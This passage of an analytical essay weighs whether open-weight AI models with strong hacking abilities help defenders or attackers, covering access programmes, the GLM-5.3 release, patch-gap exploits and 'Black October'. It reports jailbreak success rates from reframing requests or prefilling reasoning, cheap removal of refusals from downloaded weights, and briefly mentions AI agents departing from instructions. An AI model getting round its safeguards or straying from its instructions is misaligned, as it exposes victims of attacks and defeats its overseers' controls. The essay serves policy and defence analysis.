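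OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is closer to that model. Neowin contrasts Anthropic's few chosen companies with the thousands of developers OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defence. CyberScoop reports that Daybreak began with three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. In August OpenAI added the Blue level and a Red level for vulnerability research and testing whether exploits work. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* describes the conditions as identity checks, an agreed scope, monitoring and human review.

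GPT-5.4-Cyber also weakens the claim that defenders need weights to get a fine-tuned model, since OpenAI did the tuning for them. That works for needs that thousands of customers share, but a railway with forty-year-old signalling software would still have to wait for OpenAI to decide to tune a model for its needs, or tune an open-weight model itself.

### Who is left out

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose partners for whom a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimates that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate limited places, but it means that a town's water company or a 60-bed hospital won't get one.

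Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. With about 200 admitted, Glasswing had reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Its benefits extend further than that, because a hospital gets some of the benefit whenever a partner patches software that the hospital uses. The hospital only has to install the update, not run Mythos Preview itself, though many hospitals are short of staff to install updates. But no partner will look for mistakes in the hospital's own settings, or in a booking system that a local contractor wrote in 2009.

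Anthropic searches the code of small open-source projects and sends the maintainers the problems it finds, but leaves them much of the work of fixing those problems. It supports them through a program called Claude for Open Source and has formed a partnership to help them sort through bug reports. With the weights, maintainers could run searches at their own pace, if they could pay for the computing. An account with a monitored service would work nearly as well, and they would not need to run their own servers.

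Defenders outside the United States have a stronger case for weights. Most countries had no organisation in Glasswing in June, and an American company was deciding, in consultation with the American government, whose water utilities would get access first. A government that distrusts either one can download an open-weight model without asking for access.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of the more capable model, less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that its safeguards prevent ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. WinBuzzer reports that the model diverts riskier requests to a controlled route in fewer than 5% of sessions. This hardly affects most customers, but a security team's most urgent requests are likely to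 be among those diverted. Fable was one of the models that refused to help Hugging Face in July.

### When access disappears

Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone three days after its release. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

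Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to selected US organisations, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about its other US and foreign partners. A foreign water company that joined Glasswing on 2 June could therefore have lost access after ten days, with no say in the decision and no date for getting it back. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

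An order like this can't disable weights that a defender has already saved, so it is good evidence for keeping one's own model, at least as a reserve. Nearly three weeks without access is tolerable for a company checking its code for old flaws, but could be disastrous for one under attack.

The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models kept working, as did everyone else's. A reserve model also doesn't have to be the best available. A defender who had saved a good open-weight model in the spring could have used it in June, even if it found fewer flaws than Mythos 5. The suspension is therefore a good reason to keep decent open-weight models in circulation, but a much weaker reason to release the weights for each new dangerous ability as soon as it exists. Governments can also restrict future releases, so a country that relies on future downloads still depends on Beijing or Washington,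 though it would have more warning of a cutoff.

### The warning that closed models already give

Scott Alexander gives a reason to doubt that anyone needs an open release as a warning. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he observes that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If the closed models are safe and an open one turns out to be dangerous, people will have had six months to see the danger coming and plan for it, with the closed models' help.

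Alexander is writing about AI systems that might try to seize power, and he assumes for the sake of argument that developers have learned to make closed models reliably do what they intend. He discusses criminals separately. But the point about timing also applies to hacking. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, so defenders hardly needed the open release to learn that models could write exploits. Z.ai had also given partners early access before publishing. Anthropic says Glasswing spurred many organisations outside the project to check their code with models already on sale, though it doesn't say how many.

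A developer six months behind usually has nothing new to show defenders, so this objection is nearly decisive against releasing weights as a warning. The exceptions are that a closed developer may keep an ability secret, or defenders may not believe its claims about its own product. The gap between Claude's severity ratings and the maintainers' is a reason for some disbelief. But independent testers such as AISI can check most such claims through private access, so disbelief is a better argument for independent testing than for publishing weights.

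Alexander's view of politics makes the six months look less useful. He thinks the public hates preparing for a threat but is eager to react once somebody is hurt. He expects criminals to hack with open-weight models and cause billions of dollars in damage, and governments to then panic and ban the models. If he is right, warnings from closed models will reach security teams but won't get legislators to act. He doesn't conclude that anyone should publish weights to provoke a reaction. He is neutral about open weights and would rather campaigners save their influence for dangers where waiting for the first disaster would be too late.

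The objection is much weaker when defenders need to use a model. Hugging Face's staff were already reading a log of autonomous hacking, so they didn't need a warning about it. They lacked a model that would help them analyse the log. Six months' notice helps a Glasswing partner a great deal if it spends the time running Mythos Preview on its code. The notice helps a hospital outside the programme less, because the hospital has only a weaker or more restricted model and perhaps one overworked technician.

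Developers could give that hospital most of what it lacks by giving more defenders verified access and refusing fewer of their requests. That wouldn't help a power company with no internet connection, or a foreign ministry that expects the US government to cut off its access. Those defenders need weights, though a model that has been public for months is good enough for much of their work. When they face an attack that only a newer model can analyze, they will want the newest weights for their greater capability, as attackers do.

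## Do defenders act before attackers? The release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 defenders and attackers both got new weights of this kind when Z.ai, after two weeks' notice, published GLM-5.3, a model nearly as good at hacking as the closed American ones. The release is the closest thing so far to a test of the third premise, that defenders turn a new ability into protection before attackers turn it into harm. It wasn't a proper experiment, because nobody can see what would have happened that autumn without the release.

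### Two weeks' notice

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Axios reports that the company had trained the model on practice hacking tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the whole improvement came from fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. In Z.ai's own tests, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The company had wanted the model to find flaws and hadn't intended such a large gain in its ability to exploit them. Another well-funded group could in principle have given GLM-5.2 similar training without telling anyone.

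During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Maintainers of open-source projects could have a GLM model scan their code. Z.ai also opened a website about the flaws its models had found. It counted more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, which most servers run. The company presented the release as "an open shield" for defenders, but admitted that it could not control how people used or changed the weights once they were public.

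It is hard to know how many of the 2,400 flaws are new vulnerabilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites, as a reason for caution, the paper that introduced CyberGym, a benchmark on which Z.ai reported the highest score of any model. In that paper, checking 759 crashes by hand yielded 9 new vulnerabilities. Z.ai did defenders a large service if it had already checked the flaws this carefully, but otherwise it mostly gave maintainers a lot of checking to do.

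It also isn't clear how much the delay restricted access to the model's abilities. Axios describes early access as limited to the partners, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published before the weights were released, lists the model as available through Z.ai's ordinary subscription and API. Paying customers may therefore already have had access to those abilities, though on Z.ai's servers and under its rules.

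On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models nearly as good at hacking as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so he was also commenting on a competitor. The weights went up on Hugging Face as planned, and within days several developers had published modified versions.

### What outside testers found

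CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, though about four months behind the best American models, some of which only vetted customers could use.

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Z.ai's higher figure of 54.4% includes partial progress. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the score is an average of how far the model got on 41 tasks, with credit for anything it managed in any of three rounds. Attackers care about complete exploits, but they can also keep trying after a failure.

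A second Anthropic benchmark measured how often a model could take full control of a program. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded. But closed models had improved since Mythos Preview, which dated from April. The newer Mythos 5 scored 78% in Z.ai's own ExploitBench tests.

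Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside GLM-5.3. In one session, it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit, which took about a day of the model's time and less than an hour of a researcher's attention. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, combined two published flaws into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human help. The help came from experts who knew what to ask for and could tell whether the answer was right. But an expert who needs only 20 minutes per attack can run many attacks, so the model may do more for skilled criminals than Saxe expects.

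Simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, a range that covers three different situations. GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request, but complied 64% of the time when the researchers described the same request as an authorised security exercise. Writing the start of its reasoning for it raised this to 92%. The 100% came from a copy whose refusals the researchers had removed, which only someone with the weights can make. So most of the weakness would also exist in a hosted GLM-5.3 if Z.ai added no other safeguards, and better training might have reduced it. The risk that someone will remove the model's refusals comes with any open release.

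Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because, as Tom's Hardware points out, it sells closed models and is considering selling shares to the public. It also chose the tests. This matters little for the findings on the model's abilities, since CAISI separately reached much the same view. The findings on safeguards also have some outside support, because researchers at Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to attack a browser and met no refusal from Z.ai or any other company hosting it. Fasano and colleagues, who wrote Anthropic's report, conclude that the lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, but accept that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems.

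### How a patch can help an attacker

Patching should favour defenders, because a flaw stops being useful to attackers once it is fixed. But attackers can exploit the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. Firefox is open source, so Mozilla's programmers often put a fix into code that anyone can read before they ship it in an update. An attacker can compare the code before and after the fix to find the flaw. For example, if the new version checks the length of a name, the old version that everybody is still using presumably doesn't.

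Turning such a clue into an attack used to take a lot of time and skill. Ament and colleagues, working for Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only what the public could have known when that version came out. It compromised all six, the fastest in 12 hours. Each attack was a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it.

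Each additional attack costs about $1,000 in computing for someone who already has the equipment. The whole project cost more than $100,000, because the team first had to build a realistic test environment and try out its methods. The researchers meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The later attacks may have been that simple, but few such hackers could have paid for the preparation.

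The team spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks against Chrome, all of which failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attacks using better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failures do show that a program isn't an easy target just because it is popular and open to inspection.

To attack the latest Firefox versions, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw as well as the clue in the patch. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version it released on 27 October. The fix should make later attacks of this kind harder. The experiment helped defenders because the people running it wanted to report what they found.

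Firefox and Chrome both now update every week. If a fix enters the public code the day after an update, users wait six days to receive it. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit from the fix then has four days to use it, even against users who install updates immediately. The researchers recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them sooner. Hiding the source code helps less than it once did. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work backwards from finished Windows updates, though Ament and colleagues haven't tested whether open-weight models can do this.

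The patch gap also complicates the case for restricted release, because each patch from Glasswing or Daybreak that enters public code gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes. Now that a capable open-weight model is available, defenders who fix flaws with a closed model can give attackers more to work from. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence. Their experiment couldn't support one, because it tested attackers who were waiting for each fix but didn't measure how many attacks the fixes prevented.

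### What happened in "Black October"

Epoch published the experiment on 30 October, at the end of an unusually bad month for the security industry. Five serious vulnerabilities became public between 16 and 23 October. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, follows each of them.

| Software or service | Fix or block | Attacks known about two weeks later |
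| --- | --- | --- |
| PHP, a language that runs websites | 21 October | First attempt on 17 October; 24 firewalls taken over |
| Brotli, which unpacks compressed data | 21 October | On the US government's list of exploited flaws, but few details |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | Malware on users' machines from 17 October |
| GitLab, a site for storing code | 21 October | None reported, though attackers tried an earlier flaw |
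| eMudhra, which vouches for websites' identity | 17 October | None confirmed |

People online began to call the month "Black October", and established outlets took up the name, which covers very different things. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) applies it to a wave of reported incidents and also discusses AI-assisted searches for flaws. Lake's *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (2026) also includes AI agents that departed from their instructions. But a newly disclosed flaw, unlike an attack, can mean that defenders acted first, as they narrowly did with PHP.

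PHP runs on about 70% of websites whose programming language outsiders can identify. Researchers at the security firm Calif found two flaws in it that could let a stranger take over a web server. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reporting by WIRED, the researchers had built working exploits by early August, partly with closed AI tools from an OpenAI programme. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but hadn't thought it urgent. They have one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that no human attacker could have used the bug.

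The plan was to publish the fixes and the details together on 22 October. The details leaked two days early, according to *PHP2Shell* (2026), a guide from Pentest-Tools.com, and PHP brought its fixes forward to 21 October. In *The Hackening*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an account by Dan Lorenc, whose company had released corrected builds of PHP ahead of schedule. One of the original researchers had told Lorenc's team the previous Friday that something was coming in PHP, and the team found the same issue that night. A good team with modern tools may therefore need only a small clue to find a flaw.

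One of Amazon's honeypots, decoy machines that record what intruders try, logged an attempt to exploit the flaw on 17 October, four days before the fix. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the details. CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of the news breaking and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The count later reached millions.

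Defenders also moved fast. Cloudflare turned on filters against the attack about nine hours before public disclosure, including for non-paying customers. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution while it updated them.

Most of the attempts seem to have failed. An exploit for these flaws has to fit the exact set-up of each target, so one that works on one server will usually fail on another. The PHP Foundation told WIRED that it had seen no successful attack, and Wiz had seen none in its own data. The clearest exception is a campaign that took control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, two of them at an organisation affiliated with the US government. These firewalls used PHP for their control pages. Dream Research, which discovered the campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

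Early counts of victims are probably too low. Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of a security company, said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later. In November the security firm Check Point reported further attacks using the PHP flaws against organisations in several countries.

### How much of it involved open-weight models

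October's best-known discoveries came from closed models and from access programmes meant for defenders. Calif's researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, Microsoft issued its largest update ever, fixing more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude. There would have been many disclosures that month even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3.

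An experiment with the PHP flaws suggests that open-weight models weren't yet much help in exploiting them either. In Hacktron's *php2shell*, a researcher gave five models a working exploit for one server and asked them to adapt it to an isolated test server with a different set-up.

| Model | Weights | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded in 6 hours 10 minutes |
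| GLM-5.3 | Open | Failed after more than 20 hours |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Failed after more than 20 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Failed after more than 18 hours |

GLM-5.3 came closest of the three open models. It got an exploit working on a local copy but couldn't make it work over the network. Hacktron suggests that this gap may be one reason for the shortage of successful attacks, since closed services monitor their users, so criminals mostly have to use open models. The guess is reasonable, but the evidence is thin, because Hacktron published only one result per model on one target. Hacktron also partners with OpenAI. Epoch's attacks on Firefox also show that GLM-5.3 can complete a long, difficult exploit when someone has spent enough preparing the task.

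The Center for AI Safety cites a Reuters report that one criminal used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and a Microsoft announcement about a hacker who used an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. It doesn't link either campaign to an open-weight model. In August, researchers found that open-source agents were behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but they reported this before the weights of GLM-5.3 were public. Open-source agents can also often work with closed models, so this attack didn't necessarily involve an open-weight one.

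No public evidence connects the worst events of October to GLM-5.3. This does less to rule out the model's involvement than it might seem, because Z.ai has no records of what people do with downloaded copies. If attackers used open-weight and closed models equally, investigators would connect more attacks to the closed ones.

### Lambert's reconsideration

A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had claimed that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, there would have been more incidents but no sudden jump in danger. He thought his opponents had committed themselves to the testable claim that current open-weight models would cripple important systems and do a kind of harm nobody had seen before.

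The October disclosures came soon afterwards, and on 30 October Lambert publicly asked whether he had been wrong. To show that people had predicted a catastrophe, he cited the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert kept most of his view but said he was nervous about it and isn't a security expert. He now expected that people would be forced to change how they build and maintain software, and that the change would be expensive. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

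He usefully distinguishes a faster rise from a sudden jump, and technology companies working harder from public services failing. By the end of October, a faster rise and companies working harder described events better. But he also took the strain on the people who respond to attacks as a sign of "the system working", which was generous even then, because the strain meant that some victims couldn't get help.

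Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, reported the same day that defenders were struggling with attacks, new vulnerabilities and false alarms at once. By 19 November, Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, described an adviser who spent a weekend taking calls from companies under attack and found that the specialist firms he phoned for help were fully booked.

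### Attacks and losses by the end of November

The best figures come from a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, most of which reported a sharp rise in break-ins in October (*Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, The Business Times, 2026).

| Firm | October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as in October 2025 |
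| Cisco | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but no more severe incidents |
| Booz Allen | Up 27% |
| Sophos | No change in incidents |
| Huntress | No change in incidents |

Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had in the first half of the year. Its chief executive says that when one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the criminals asked it to wait because they were too busy to collect.

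These firms sell help after attacks and don't all count incidents the same way. Some of the rise may also come from worried customers. Wiz, for example, reported three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches, and some of those suspicions will be false. Still, two firms reported no increase, which suggests the survey wasn't only advertising. Rapid7's figures fit Lambert's view best. A vice-president there described October as part of a year-long climb, with many more minor intrusions but no increase in severe ones.

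The largest loss was the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. Lambert warns against reading too much into it, because thieves have robbed such exchanges for years. The survey doesn't connect that theft, or the rise in incidents, to any particular model. The experts Reuters interviewed blamed freely available agent tools that let AI systems carry out long operations almost unaided.

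### How quickly people installed the fixes

Wiz found that the number of internet-facing machines with the PHP flaws fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. An organisation that fixed 999 of its 1,000 servers would still count among them, and an attacker may need only the remaining server.

Many owners had no simple update to install. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions the maintainers no longer supported. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that users of these old versions got no official release. PHP published source code patches for three of them, and some Linux distributors supplied ready-made packages. Other owners didn't know they had PHP, because it was inside a firewall or some other product. A week after the fix, the Dutch national cyber security centre was tracking 757 products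 that might contain the flaws. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and was still investigating 354.

Even a careful team can install the wrong update. Alpine Linux, a volunteer project, tried to protect its GitLab server but installed version 19.3.4, when the fix was in 19.3.5. Attackers targeted the server on 20 and 21 October. The project found no sign that they had succeeded but couldn't rule it out, so it rebuilt the server and reset every password.

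Plex users had the most time to update, but Plex mostly runs on machines in homes and small offices, where people often leave software alone until it breaks. Plex fixed its flaws in early August, more than two months before a researcher published a description of them on 16 October. Attacks began about a day later.

### What two weeks could achieve

Z.ai's notice was long enough to help defenders who can act within days. Browser makers had time for two weekly updates. If Z.ai's partners had found a serious browser flaw on the first day, users could have had the fix before the weights came out. A company like Cloudflare can protect millions of websites with one new filter. A security team that hadn't tested an AI model on its own systems could at least have started testing one.

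It wasn't long enough to fix as many flaws as Z.ai claimed. Between May and November, Anthropic's public count of patched open-source flaws grew by about 45 every two weeks. At that pace, maintainers would need about two years to patch all 2,400, though some may have had patches already. Volunteers can't always fix even a single difficult flaw quickly. Calif had working PHP exploits in early August, and the patch came out about eleven weeks later, rushed because of a leak.

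Defenders also couldn't learn from the notice of the model's release which flaws people would later find with it. Even if Mozilla had used those two weeks to fix every known bug in Firefox, attackers could still have used GLM-5.3 to exploit clues in the fixes Mozilla published in September and October. Protection from those attacks depends on how fast Mozilla normally ships updates and how fast users install them. A hospital that takes a month to install a patch could hardly have changed that in the second half of August. It would have had a better chance if it had started in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

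## Do uncontrolled copies add more misuse than the warning prevents?

When Z.ai's two weeks ended, slow defenders such as that hospital had to keep working while other people copied, altered and republished GLM-5.3. The fourth premise of the early-warning argument is that misuse of these copies adds less harm than the warning prevents.

A short formula shows what someone would need to know to check this. Suppose that attackers would do a certain amount of damage in a year without the release. Let p be the share of damage that defenders prevent because of the release, and m the proportional increase in attacks that the copies cause. The damage after the release is (1 + m)(1 − p) times what it would have been, so the release helps only if

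(1 + m)(1 − p) < 1, which simplifies to m < p/(1 − p).

If defenders prevent 10% of the damage, the release does more good than harm as long as attacks rise by less than about 11%. The available research doesn't measure the rise in attacks or the share of damage prevented for any model. Most of it counts copies, and a smaller part traces actual attacks.

### What removing refusals costs

Someone with a model's weights can usually remove its trained refusals cheaply. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-weight model in 2024 for under $200. That took some expertise, but *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), an NPR report, describes free software that now does it in as little as a few minutes. UK AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights.

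Models lose little capability when they are modified this way. Sokhansanj gave about 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of them on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Only about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense. This test measured compliance, not the quality of the answers, but earlier research he cites found little loss on general benchmarks.

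The 80% figure is a weaker measure of danger than it seems, because nearly half of the requests concern Chinese rules, and some ask for things that are legal in most countries, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence. Compliance with requests for plainly harmful instructions, such as a phishing script aimed at elderly people, is a better measure. It rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

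### Three counts of stripped models

In the most recent count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 repositories it found. It identified 3,471 original safeguard-stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 harmful datasets.

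The people who strip the models are mostly different from those who republish them. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Republishing is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. The largest of the three takes requests from other users and has partly automated the work. Each original had 2.4 copies on average, but one producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each.

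Producers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025. The rate then rose to about 338, after someone released a program that automates the removal of refusals.

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software that uses, recommends or defaults to these models. It found 1,643 applications and classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and security tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. Nine applications were dedicated malware generators.

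The malicious share is the least reliable of these figures. GPT-5 classified each item once, nobody checked the results by hand, and 10a Labs didn't measure the error rate. The category is also broad, covering hacking and fraud tools as well as any content that specifically exploits the lack of refusals. The study counts repositories, so the same weights can appear several times, and it doesn't show how many people use them. The applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks) in total, an average of about seven each, so most of them probably have few users.

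Lin, Li and colleagues had already made a similar survey in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025). They traced how models and datasets on Hugging Face descend from one another and used those links to infer which models lacked safeguards.

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they counted | Any model without working safeguards | Models with labels such as "uncensored" | Models stripped on purpose, their copies, and related datasets |
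| Repositories | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Share that were compressed | 75% | 47.5% | 66% |
| Check on the count | 84 sampled models, all confirmed | 20 models tested | None by people |
| GitHub applications found | 229 | – | 1,643 |
| Classed as malicious | 14 (6%) | – | 411 (25%) |

The totals aren't comparable. Lin and colleagues included ordinary base models, such as the first Mistral 7B, which had no refusals to remove. That model alone had over 19 million downloads. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so he may also have counted some models whose refusals nobody had removed.

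The gap between 6% and 25% matters more. In the study by Lin and colleagues, two security professionals spent a week reading the applications and flagged one as malicious only when they agreed. All 14 they flagged were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and none was for hacking. Some of the gap may be real, because 10a Labs searched later and more widely. But a classifier that labels too much software malicious would produce the same gap.

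For scale, Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of all his models together. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time.

More copies don't necessarily mean more use. New applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before automation made stripped models plentiful. 10a Labs links it to a separate site that let people install a model with one command. Someone who wants a model that won't refuse needs only one that is easy to install, so the thousandth stripped model probably adds much less misuse than the first few did.

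### Why takedowns fail

If Hugging Face deletes a stripped model, the compressed copies stay up because each is a complete set of files in somebody else's repository, not a link to the original. A search for exact duplicates of the deleted files would also miss them, because compression changes the stored numbers. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied (3,826) on at least one of five other hubs.

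The account with the second-largest number of compressed copies (936) disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says copies of those models persist elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many, or whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed the originals.

Closing the few accounts that do most of the republishing would have more effect than deleting originals one by one. In Sokhansanj's data, the five most popular accounts had 60.6% of downloads. It is less clear how much people depend on compressed copies. They made up 47.5% of his repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which suggests that most people take the full-size versions. But the 10.1% figure is probably too low, because the account that 10a Labs ranks first for compressed copies alone had 21.5% of all downloads.

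Even if every hub deleted every stripped model, people could make new ones as long as the official weights stayed public. Stripping a large model costs under $200, and a small one much less, so the delay would be short. Takedowns would still deter casual users.

Hugging Face doesn't try very hard to remove these models. Lin and colleagues say that uploading them violates its content policy, but that it steps in only when users report something. Its moderators can then delete what they judge inappropriate. The site tolerates models that merely don't refuse requests. According to WYSU, it listed about 600 models labelled "abliterated" in 2024 and over 6,000 in the spring of 2026, and its moderators could find them with one search. Lin and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and the five other hubs, and two of the smaller ones, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements.

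A stricter policy would meet resistance. The developer of the program that automatically removes refusals from models told NPR he is working to keep it available if the platforms take such models down.

### Models that hardly refuse to begin with

Counts of stripped models leave out original models that would do the same work without being stripped. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model and didn't answer TechCrunch's questions.

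UK AISI similarly reports that safeguards largely didn't hinder its tests of recent open-weight models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused. Anthropic later got GLM-5.3 to comply in most of its tests using simple techniques.

This weakens the case for moderating hubs to reduce misuse. By CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, while 41% of the models in 10a Labs' study had only 3 to 8 billion weights. A criminal who can afford the hardware would get more from the official GLM-5.2 than from most of the stripped models on Hugging Face, and no content policy forbids the official model. But SaferAI's result comes from test tasks and doesn't show how many people have used the model to commit crimes.

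### What attackers have done with open-weight models

Some of the clearest evidence comes from people who sell AI services to criminals. Three researchers who later worked on *Consiglieres in the Shadow* studied 212 such services and identified eight models behind them. For the later paper, Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved models without safeguards. Twenty advertised applications, mostly for writing malicious code, hacking or sexual role-play. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private equivalent without paying for one.

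Some advertised services, such as WormGPT, claimed to run on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 that could hardly find new software flaws. Criminals evidently wanted a model that wouldn't refuse, even if it was weak. But they had other ways to get one. Some services in the earlier study relied on jailbreaks, which also work on closed models.

Other evidence is anecdotal. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives. On a crime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls was recommended software that removes a model's refusals. Neither case shows that anyone used an AI's answers to commit a crime.

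In one hacking campaign, investigators know which model the attacker used. Palo Alto Networks describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who gave DeepSeek control of an agent that could choose targets, download published exploits and try them. On 7 May 2026 the agent looked for vulnerable copies of one program, found nothing it could exploit, and picked a more popular program with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these and found three with known flaws, but its attacks failed because of how the owners had configured the software. The hacker did all the confirmed damage by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 machines. Investigators learned all this because the agent had accidentally put the hacker's files on the open internet.

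This hacker's agent used DeepSeek through the developer's own paid service rather than downloaded weights, so DeepSeek could have watched for abuse and closed the account. OpenAI's safeguards blocked some requests, and OpenAI disabled an account it connects with the campaign before the security firm Palo Alto Networks shared its findings. The firm thinks such controls pushed the hacker towards a more permissive model. If that is right, the misuse depended on finding a model that would comply with the requests, and published weights are one of several ways to get one.

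### The attack on Taiwan's government

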